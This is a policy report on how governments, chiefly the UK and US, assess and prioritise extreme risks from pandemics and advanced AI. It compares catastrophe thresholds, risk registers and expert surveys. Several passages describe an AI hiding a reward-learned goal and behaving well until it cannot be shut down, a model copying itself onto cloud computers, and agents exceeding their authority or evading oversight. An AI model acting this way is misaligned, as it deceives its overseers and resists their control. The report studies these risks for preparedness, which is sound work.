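# How governments can manage extreme risks from biology and advanced AI

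## What counts as an extreme risk and why governments are asked to manage it

An extreme risk is a risk of low or unknown probability whose worst plausible outcome is mass death or lasting damage to a whole society. Examples include severe pandemics and the misuse or failure of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents that run on them. Nuclear war, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes are also extreme risks.

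Extreme risks are hard for officials to manage partly because the disasters may not happen while they are in office. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening in any year has about a 4% chance of happening in a four-year term and about a 26% chance in a thirty-year career. Most officials who spend money on preventing it will never see it happen or know whether the money helped. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued for spending anyway in a commentary for Project Syndicate, a year after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If a tsunami of that size kills 250,000 people once a century, it kills an average of 2,500 a year, and Posner argued that warning systems and public education would have cost far less than losses on that scale. Such an average can be estimated from past tsunamis, but there is no comparable record for an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond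 human control.

### How big is a catastrophe?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Some philosophers use the term more broadly. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a set of proposals to the UK government, also counts the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

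Governments and researchers have not agreed on how much harm makes a risk "catastrophic". The US Congress defined the word without giving a number. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), a public list of serious risks scored by likelihood and impact, reserves it for the top level of a five-level impact scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues needed a threshold for a survey of 272 AI experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Shulman and Thornley needed one for an economic argument about public spending in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*.

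| Source | What the threshold defines | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code | Global catastrophic risk | Events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" |
| UK government | Impact level 5, "catastrophic" | Example indicators: over 1,000 deaths, over 2,000 casualties, or a cost of tens of billions of pounds |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI | For example, over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms |
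| Ord and colleagues | Global catastrophic risk | As a rough guide, the loss of 10% or more of the human population |
| Shulman and Thornley | Global catastrophe | At least 5 billion deaths |

The highest death toll in the table is five million times the lowest. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 killed between 20 and 40 million people, by Posner's figure. That is far more than the survey's test requires, but well below the thresholds that Ord and colleagues and Shulman and Thornley use. Whether the pandemic set back human civilisation in the American statute's sense is debatable.

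Each threshold suits its purpose. A register that puts rail accidents, floods and pandemics on one chart needs a top level that starts fairly low. But that level has no upper limit, so an event that kills 2,000 people in Britain and one that kills 500,000 get the same score for deaths. Thresholds also differ within a single government. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) starts its catastrophic level for deaths at 5,001, so an outbreak that killed 3,000 people would be catastrophic on the register's scale and "significant" on the agency's.

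The survey's financial marker complicates the comparison further. Dividing its $100 billion by the one million deaths at the same level gives $100,000 a death, far below the value US regulators place on avoiding a death. Saeri and colleagues accept that the markers at a given level may not be equivalent. An expert thinking of the financial marker would call many more events catastrophic than one thinking of deaths.

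The choice of threshold can determine which risks count as extreme. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the first US government assessment of these risks on the health effects of climate change. The assessment used a threshold from an earlier report, the deaths of 25% of the population, or about 2 billion people worldwide, and found no published study that suggested a single mass-death event of that size. A threshold of a million deaths might well have led to a different conclusion. Readers comparing two official documents therefore need to check what threshold each one uses and whether it applies to one country or to the world.

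### How a catastrophe could come about

A biological catastrophe can begin naturally, by accident or on purpose. A new pathogen can emerge in nature and spread through a population without immunity faster than health services can respond, as COVID-19 did. Outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging, according to *A World on the Edge* (2026), the latest report of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board. A pathogen can also escape from a laboratory. Shulman and Thornley point to numerous reports of such leaks, and to continuing research that makes pathogens more transmissible, more lethal or harder to treat. Many countries ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the technology and expertise. Far more people have the necessary skills now. Shulman and Thornley also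 see no strong reason why an engineered disease could not be both very contagious and very deadly.

Official and outside views of laboratory accidents differ. Ord and colleagues warn that accidental and deliberate releases could have worse consequences than COVID-19. The 2025 UK register puts the chance of an accidental laboratory release at less than 0.2% in five years and rates its impact at 2 out of 5. Part of the gap probably comes from method. The register rates a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk after assessors have excluded the highly unlikely extremes that worry Ord and colleagues.

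An AI catastrophe could come from misuse, loss of control or the failure of systems on which a society depends. Misuse means that a person or state uses AI to cause harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, gives the example of cyberattacks, where AI tools reduce the time, money and expertise an attacker needs. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Shulman and Thornley describe one way this could happen. Developers train a system by rewarding some outputs over others, and the system may end up with a goal that earns high reward but differs from what the developers wanted. If capable enough, it may also learn that being switched off would frustrate that goal, and so behave well until humans can no longer stop it. Critical systems could also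 fail without misuse or loss of control. If banks, power grids or armed forces come to rely on AI for decisions that people no longer have time to check, an error in one place could spread to others.

The routes overlap, and so do the two fields. Using an AI model to help make a biological weapon is both a misuse of AI and a biological threat. How seriously people take the AI routes depends a good deal on what kind of technology they think AI is. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes people who regard the dangers as hype, people who see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades, and people who expect systems more capable than humans and perhaps beyond their control. The view that AI is mostly hype has become harder to defend. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an international report from November,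 records that some leading systems have matched or passed human baselines on particular kinds of task. It also finds that misuse and critical-system risks have already caused real harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic loss of control remain poorly understood.

### Why markets provide too little protection

Companies protect themselves against fire and theft without much prompting because they bear the loss. With extreme risks, most of the harm falls on other people, which economists call an externality. A laboratory that spends less on containment keeps the savings, and an AI developer that releases a model early wins customers, but in both cases other people bear most of the added risk. Competition makes this worse. Shulman and Thornley describe a "winner's curse" in which several developers each judge whether a system is safe enough to deploy, and the one most likely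 to go ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger.

The usual legal remedy is to make the company pay for the damage, but a company can pay no more than it owns. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, modelled a pandemic at three levels of severity and put the worldwide economic loss over five years at between $7.3 trillion and $41.7 trillion. If a company with $100 billion in assets did work that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic as costly as the mildest of those scenarios, the expected damage would be $7.3 billion. The company's own expected loss would be at most $100 million, because it could lose only its assets. If its directors looked only at the balance sheet, they would turn down a $500 million safeguard that eliminated the risk, although the benefit to society would be more than fourteen times the cost.

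Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, because an insurer can use other customers' premiums to cover one customer's losses. This works less well in a pandemic, when thousands of customers have losses at the same time.

Protection against extreme risks is also a public good. A system that detects new diseases early protects people whether or not they paid for it, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for others. Each potential buyer therefore has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. A government can avoid this by taxing everyone, but the same problem arises between countries. Posner noted that poorer and smaller states may hold back in the hope that richer ones will pay, and that richer ones may hold back to avoid rewarding them for it.

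Governments may still manage these risks badly. Posner lists politicians' short terms and the limited number of dangers officials can attend to among the reasons such risks are neglected. The market-failure argument establishes only that private choices will leave too much risk in place and that correcting them takes some form of collective action.

### Prevention, preparedness and response

Prevention lowers the chance that a disaster happens, preparedness lowers the harm if it does, and response is what governments and others do once it has begun. In biology, improving laboratory training and equipment is prevention, developing prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics is preparedness, and vaccinating the public during an outbreak is response. For AI, testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release is prevention, building a reliable way to shut it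 down is preparedness, and shutting it down is response. Some measures serve both prevention and response. For example, the ability to trace an engineered pathogen to its maker may deter an attacker and helps investigators after an attack.

The distinction matters for budgets because preparing for one risk helps with others more often than preventing it does. The UK government plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists national stockpiles and expert response teams among the capabilities the government keeps for any emergency. Each cause needs its own prevention, however, since laboratory containment does nothing to stop a cyberattack. For risks of human extinction, governments have to rely almost entirely on prevention because no response would be possible afterward.

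### How the idea reached governments

Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) was an early attempt to treat these dangers as one problem for public policy. It focused on asteroid impacts, a hypothetical particle accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner argued that all four deserved more attention, and that cost-benefit analysis could guide the response even where the probabilities were little better than informed guesses. In *The Big One*, a long review of the book, Parson (2007) agreed that each risk deserved more effort but found the common method thin and unevenly applied. Parson thought the persuasive arguments were those specific to each risk.

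Posner left natural pandemics out of the book because they seemed too small to count, and superintelligent machines because they seemed decades of scientific work away. But by the time of the tsunami commentary, Posner was listing natural epidemics among the catastrophic risks.

In Britain the idea gained support after COVID-19. The government's 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy called for attention to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats". That June the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published *Future Proof*, by Ord and colleagues. *Future Proof* concentrated on AI and biosecurity (measures against natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats) because climate change and nuclear weapons already had far more attention in policy circles. It proposed an £8.3 million-a-year overhaul of risk management, including a government chief risk officer.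 It also proposed spending £1 million a year on a single body responsible for preparedness against all biological threats, and £35 million a year on computing power for AI safety research and other socially useful work. Its other proposals included checks on all orders for synthetic DNA and a rule to keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

They compared these sums with the cost of the pandemic, which raised the forecast UK deficit for 2020/21 by £339 billion between March and November 2020. The comparison shows that the proposals were affordable, but not how much harm they would have averted. They also argued for acting quickly, because they expected public willingness to act to fade as the pandemic receded.

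The United States put the idea into law the following year. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2022, and LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), lists one further sponsor from each party. According to ProPublica's page on the same Act (2022), the bill's definition of global catastrophic risk also covered events that would "destroy" civilisation. The bill did not pass on its own, but Congress included a version of it in a much larger act that became law on 23 December 2022. The final text dropped "destroy" from that definition and defined existential risk separately. It also required a national assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security first published in the autumn of 2024. According to Pielke, Congress asked for the assessment to cover six subjects: AI, asteroids and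 comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and severe pandemics, including natural ones.

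## Assessing extreme risks in a national risk register

Officials and emergency services use a national risk register to decide what to plan for, so a risk that is missing or scored too low may get no plan. Britain's register is worth studying because the government publishes a detailed account of how it scores risks.

The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. An official told the UK Parliament in 2020 that the classified assessment covered about 130 risks. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, has 95 entries (87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios), up from 89 in the 2025 edition. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) lists seven additions, including cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure, and one removal, the disruption of Russian gas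 supplies.

### The steps of the assessment

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across the British government, runs the assessment and begins by asking departments, scientists, companies and academics which risks to include. Each risk has a risk owner, the department or official accountable for assessing and managing it. As the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains, officials choose risks that represent the range of emergencies the country could face, rather than trying to list every risk.

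The owner then works with experts to write a reasonable worst-case scenario. The scenario describes one event in enough detail for assessors to estimate deaths, costs and disruption. If another version of the event would have very different effects or need different planning, the owner adds a separate scenario. Flooding, for example, has three scenarios, covering coasts, rivers and surface water.

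Next, assessors estimate the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period. For accidents and natural hazards the period is five years, and the estimate comes from data, modelling and expert judgement. For malicious risks such as terrorism the period is two years, because these threats change faster. Here, assessors weigh an attacker's intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. They sort both kinds of estimate into the same five bands. The yearly figures below assume the chance is the same every year.

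| Score | Chance in the period | Yearly chance, five-year period | Yearly chance, two-year period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |

The Cabinet Office uses one scale so that readers can compare risks, but the comparison is rough because it assesses the likelihood of different risks over different periods. If a biological attack and a laboratory accident are both at the bottom of band 3, the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year.

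Assessors score impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. They combine these into one overall score. For deaths, level 1 covers up to 8, level 2 up to 40, level 3 up to 200, level 4 up to 1,000 and level 5 anything higher.

Experts from inside and outside government then challenge the scenario and the scores. They look for missing evidence, inconsistent scoring and long-term trends that the owner has overlooked. Assessors also give each score a confidence rating. The register shows these ratings as lines extending from the risk's position on a chart of likelihood against impact.

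Finally, the government publishes the results but withholds some details. It groups the most sensitive risks and shows only each group's average position, so readers cannot tell whether one risk in a group is much worse than the others. Until recently, the government reviewed the whole assessment periodically. Officials now reassess individual risks as evidence changes, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

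### The pandemic entry

In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government gives a future pandemic an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. If the chance of a pandemic is *p* in every year, the chance of five years without one is (1 − *p*)⁵. Setting this to 95% gives a yearly chance of about 1.0%, and setting it to 75% gives about 5.6%. Over twenty years, the same rates imply a 19–68% chance of at least one pandemic.

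The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, the entry in the 2023 edition of the register, describes a respiratory disease that makes half the population ill. Of those who fall ill, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die, which means about 1.34 million people in hospital and up to 840,000 deaths in an emergency lasting at least nine months. Multiplying 840,000 by the yearly chance of such a pandemic gives an average of roughly 8,600 to 47,000 deaths a year.

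This average is probably too high as a forecast. The scenario assumes that neither the government nor the public succeeds in slowing the disease. That assumption helps officials work out how much protection the country needs, but they don't expect it to come true. The likelihood band is also wide, with an upper limit five times its lower limit. Even so, the calculation gives a minister some idea of the scale of the problem, which "5 for impact, 4 for likelihood" does not.

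### Why planning for influenza misled the UK

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. That high score did not protect the country from COVID-19. The government had recognised that a pandemic was one of the worst things that could happen to the country, but it had planned for influenza rather than a coronavirus.

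Every edition before 2023 built its pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness. Officials assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spread easily through the air. They treated other new diseases as a separate and much smaller risk. According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the 2017 edition estimated up to 100 deaths from an emerging disease other than influenza. Planners therefore had no scenario for a huge outbreak of a disease unlike influenza.

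The assumption had some basis, since respiratory diseases have a good deal in common, including rapid spread at close range and a lack of immediate countermeasures. But Mengesha and colleagues argue that the preparations failed to anticipate asymptomatic transmission, the spread of the virus by people who did not feel ill. This single difference between the scenario and the real event undermined much of the plan, because isolating people once they have symptoms does much less good against a disease that spreads this way.

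Official reviews have since criticised the assessment itself. A member of the committee that had examined the system described a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks in a House of Lords debate (*Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2023). The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method in 2023 and, as Mengesha and colleagues report, recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying closer attention to how risks affect one another. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also made recommendations on how the government assesses risks. In the foreword to the 2025 register, the minister Pat McFadden accepted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been.

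The government has changed parts of its pandemic planning. The pandemic entry in the 2023 register has variations for a new coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection, and officials now plan for five routes of transmission. The UK Health Security Agency has separate scenarios for influenza and coronavirus pandemics in its own assessment.

The 2023 entry, however, still describes its main scenario as influenza-like. The agency decided that its method was unsuitable for "Disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a pathogen not yet known. It expected such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios, but admitted that it could not guarantee this. Officials made much the same assumption about influenza before 2020. Planners can catch this mistake by changing one property of the scenario, such as when people become infectious or which age group is most at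 risk, and asking which parts of the plan would still work.

### What the scores can hide

The register's methods are better suited to floods and power cuts than to extreme risks. Low scores or missing entries could affect security strategy as well as emergency planning. Blagden (2018), in *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, notes that British governments since 2010 have based their five-yearly security strategies on the assessment.

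One problem with using a reasonable worst case is that it leaves out more severe outcomes. The pandemic scenario assumes that 2.5% of people who fall ill would die, but the government's modelling advisers wrote in November 2018 that a higher rate "cannot be ruled out". If a disease made as many people ill and killed 10% of them, about 3.4 million people in Britain would die.

Governments have good practical reasons to exclude a less likely but much deadlier pandemic than the official scenario when planning hospital capacity, since a health service built for it would be unaffordable. Excluding it is harder to defend when deciding how much to spend on prevention, because a pandemic that is a tenth as likely as the official scenario but ten times as deadly adds just as much to the average yearly death toll.

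The top impact level hides larger differences because it has no upper limit. Up to 1,000 deaths, the upper limit of each level is about five times that of the level below. If the levels continued this way, the pandemic scenario would be at level 9. Instead, the 2026 chart puts it in the same box as a failure of the water supply, which officials moved up to level 5 because they had underestimated its effects on essential services. Both may deserve the top score, but an official with money for only one of them cannot tell from the chart which could kill more people. A simple check is to multiply the deaths in a scenario by ten. If the score stays the same, it cannot help with decisions about extreme risks.

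The scores also mainly measure harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. The 2025 register rates the impact of a nuclear miscalculation not involving Britain or its allies at 4 out of 5, one level below a pandemic. That score may be right for British emergency services, but it does not measure the harm to the world.

Short time horizons also leave some risks out of the assessment. Mengesha and colleagues write that the classified assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and those with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance in a year. Official documents show that both rules existed. According to an account released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the entry criteria required a "credible possibility" that the risk would occur within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year, though the criteria also allowed other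 credible evidence. A minister's answer in StreetGuide's *Emergencies* (2019) confirms that assessors at that time scored every risk over a two-year horizon.

The two-year rule is now partly out of date, because by the 2022 assessment officials were scoring accidents and natural hazards over five years. Mengesha and colleagues cite sources from 2018 and 2021 for the rules. It is less clear whether the 1-in-100,000 floor still applies, because the Cabinet Office's published method sets no minimum likelihood for its lowest band. The floor was never very restrictive. The lowest band starts at about 1 in 2,500 a year, so a risk could be forty times less likely than that and still qualify.

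The short horizon probably matters more. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee, "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Moving to five years helps with natural pandemics, because their likelihood changes slowly enough that officials can extend a five-year estimate to twenty years without much error. It helps less with AI, where a danger that is negligible now could become serious by the time a new regulator or laboratory is ready to deal with it. The government still assesses malicious risks, including biological attacks, over two years.

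### Why AI is on a different list

The British government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a continuing problem that does damage over years. The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events needing an emergency response. It last included chronic risks in 2020. The government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* now covers 26 chronic risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance, the expansion of engineering biology, and the use and capability of AI.

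Officials and scientists produced the analysis by reviewing research, holding workshops about possible futures and mapping how the risks affect one another. They considered ordinary probability scores less effective for problems that are spread across society and have no clear beginning or end. The analysis covers the present situation and how it might develop, and includes an exercise for working through scenarios from one year to more than twenty years ahead. This approach avoids the register's short horizon but makes AI hard to compare with a pandemic or a power failure.

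The chronic label fits some harms from AI well because they would build up over time. The 2023 register's examples were an increase in misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled the technology badly. Officials acknowledged even then that AI's implications spanned both chronic and acute risks. The owners of acute risks must now provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks make their risks worse. For example, AI can automate cyber attacks and reduce the skill an attacker needs.

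The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also keeps a separate AI risk register. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next national register would include loss of control over AI. The minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to an entry. He replied that the department's AI register already included loss-of-control scenarios and covered risks to national security, defence, the economy and society (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave no likelihood or impact scores.

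#### Should loss of control be an acute risk?

Adding a risk to the national register would give it a worst-case scenario, a named department to assess it and a list of what the country would need to respond. Local planners and companies that run essential services would also see the entry.

Some loss-of-control scenarios clearly meet the government's definition of an acute risk. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. Somebody would have to detect this, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need legal powers to make the cloud company shut the model down. The government can plan for all of this without knowing how likely the event is. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the register excludes such scenarios by design, because it requires a likelihood estimate, covers only the next few years and classes AI as a chronic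 risk. They propose that governments plan around the capabilities needed in many different crises.

The government has begun to treat loss of control as a possible emergency. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026), ministers announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. They warned that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. They also said they would explore stronger protection for hospitals and utilities against AI systems that evade human oversight.

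Governments have reasons to hesitate before adding an entry for AI. Any likelihood score would depend heavily on guesswork, but people might treat it as a measurement once it was on the chart. A single official scenario could also repeat the influenza mistake by preparing the country for one kind of AI failure when another was more likely. Some of the damage would come through events that already have entries, such as cyber attacks and power failures, so planners might count the same harm twice.

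Uncertainty about the likelihood of losing control of AI is a weak reason to leave that risk out of the UK's national risk register, which the Cabinet Office describes as a planning tool and not a prediction. It is a better argument against giving the risk a single confident score. Assessors already estimate the likelihood of attacks that have never happened, and they can give a score a low confidence rating. The register also includes an unknown pathogen, even though the UK Health Security Agency thought its own similar method could not handle one. The government could add an acute entry with several loss-of-control scenarios and leave the slower effects of AI in the chronic analysis.

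### The American assessment

The United States has tried a design that depends much less on scores. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required an assessment covering the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency commissioned it from a centre run by RAND, an American research organisation. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) studied the six hazards Congress had named. For each, they described the worst consequences, estimated the likelihood where they could, rated the evidence and judged whether the risk would change over the next decade.

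| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain", with no figure | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Severe pandemic | No overall figure; human behaviour raises it | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
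| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that eruptions happen; limited on timing and global effects |
| Asteroid or comet | About once in 10 million years for global devastation | A geological record and astronomical observations |

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably rise further in the coming decade, but they could not determine with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change.

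Unlike the British chart, their main chart plots the quality of the evidence against the geographical reach of the damage and leaves likelihood out. This is useful because the quality of the evidence affects what a government should do next. Willis and colleagues recommend drawing up plans where there is enough evidence, paying for research where more would help, and adapting plans where research cannot remove the uncertainty. They also separate natural pandemics from engineered ones. Britain's register gives one likelihood for a future pandemic, so readers cannot see how much weaker the evidence is for an engineered disease.

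The American method's longer horizon and fixed list keep very rare events under consideration. A supervolcanic eruption, with a frequency of once in 15,000 years, would have passed the old British 1-in-100,000 test, but an asteroid causing global devastation would have been a hundred times too unlikely. However, because the American method has no common scale, it gives officials little help in comparing pandemics with AI when they have to divide a budget between them.

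The treatment of AI also had a serious gap. Willis and colleagues listed ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions and the ability to withdraw a faulty system. But they marked response and recovery as not applicable, because they considered the ways a catastrophe could unfold too uncertain. The same reasoning would have stopped governments from planning for unknown diseases. In October 2025, four RAND researchers published a case for planning a response to loss of control, which Mengesha and colleagues cite. Two of the four had worked on the 2024 assessment.

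### Scoring AI with the British method

Australia has no national risk assessment, so researchers there used Britain's. They asked 64 experts in AI and governance to assess five threats, and summarised the results in *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025). Two of the threats were AI agents that are incompetent or untrustworthy, and AI agents that exceed their authority or pursue goals their users did not set. The other three were the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify; wider access to dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons; and a laboratory losing control of a model.

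For each threat, the experts estimated the chance that it would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it did. They ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority and gave it a 40–50% chance of causing such harm. If that happened, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or between $2 billion and $20 billion in economic damage a year. They put the chance for loss of control at 10–20%. Depending on the threat, between 78% and 93% of the experts rated the government's existing measures as inadequate.

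The researchers compared these results with the British register and concluded that loss of control was similar to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. The numbers do not support that conclusion. "Moderate" harm in the study meant more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs, which is roughly the threshold for the second of Britain's five impact levels. The 10–20% therefore includes loss-of-control events that kill as few as ten people, while Britain's 5–25% is the chance of a pandemic scenario in which up to 840,000 people could die. Estimating severity separately does not solve this problem, because it does not show how much of the 10–20% comes from the worst events. A fair comparison would require asking the experts for the chance of a loss-of-control event that killed, say, 100,000 people.

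The choice of experts may also have affected the results, because people who work on AI governance may worry more about AI than other specialists do. But the exercise weakens one practical objection to an acute entry for AI, because the researchers wrote discrete scenarios, collected scores and published their method so that regulators and security agencies could repeat the work. Willis and colleagues had looked at the evidence on AI a year earlier and declined to give a probability.

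## Setting priorities when the probabilities are disputed

A government that can afford a pandemic warning system or an AI safety laboratory, but not both, needs some idea of how likely each kind of disaster is. Because there are no past cases to count, officials have to ask people for estimates, and these can differ by a factor of seventy depending on who is asked and the exact question.

### A survey of 272 AI experts

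Saeri and colleagues surveyed their 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of its members were from Europe or North America. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

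For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this for a scenario in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and again for one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The catastrophic level started at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

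| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive race between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken. With pragmatic measures, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

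Combining these figures into one would be a mistake because the risks are not independent and some overlap. For example, an AI model that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Treating 24 risks as independent, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts to estimate this overall chance.

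### Why another panel's figure is seventy times lower

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its panel of experts in May and June 2026. The experts put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

Much of the gap probably comes from how catastrophe is defined. The institute's definition requires the deaths of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Delphi panel's definition includes events that kill a million people, or nobody at all if they cost enough money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that its panel also considered a major AI-driven harm event, which had a lower threshold, and thought it more likely than not by 2050. In the same survey, the panel gave a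 2% chance of an event that met the 10% threshold.

Press coverage can omit the definition behind a probability. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the Delphi result as a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that might kill millions of people. An expert could have given the same answer while thinking of a $100 billion financial loss, which also met the study's threshold. A loss of that size is not very remote. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already did more damage than that each year.

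The choice of experts probably also pushed up the Delphi figures. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Others nominated themselves on a public form. People worried about AI are more likely to volunteer for such a survey, and each expert rated the risks in their own specialty, which they may take more seriously than outsiders do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than do superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions.

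The estimate also depends on how researchers summarise the answers. The Delphi figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the average is 9.9% but the median, the answer in the middle, is 1%.

Small changes in wording can change survey results. Shulman and Thornley point out that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave answers that were "implausibly sensitive" to minor rephrasing. Organisers can also misread their own questions. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's account of its expert panel, at first reported some answers as plain probabilities when panellists had been predicting which scenario other panellists would choose. The institute later corrected the text.

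An official who receives a probability of catastrophe should ask how many deaths count as a catastrophe, whether financial losses alone would qualify, who gave the estimates, and whether the figure is their mean or median. The figure is of little use for setting priorities without these details.

### How the forecasters have fared

Checking old forecasts is one way to decide whom to believe. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Both groups thought human-made biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*.

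By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three other AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

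Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which gives governments a good reason to consult a group rather than a single adviser.

Forecasters who did well on the short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about human extinction than those who did badly, so the results do not show whose view of the long-run risks to trust. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

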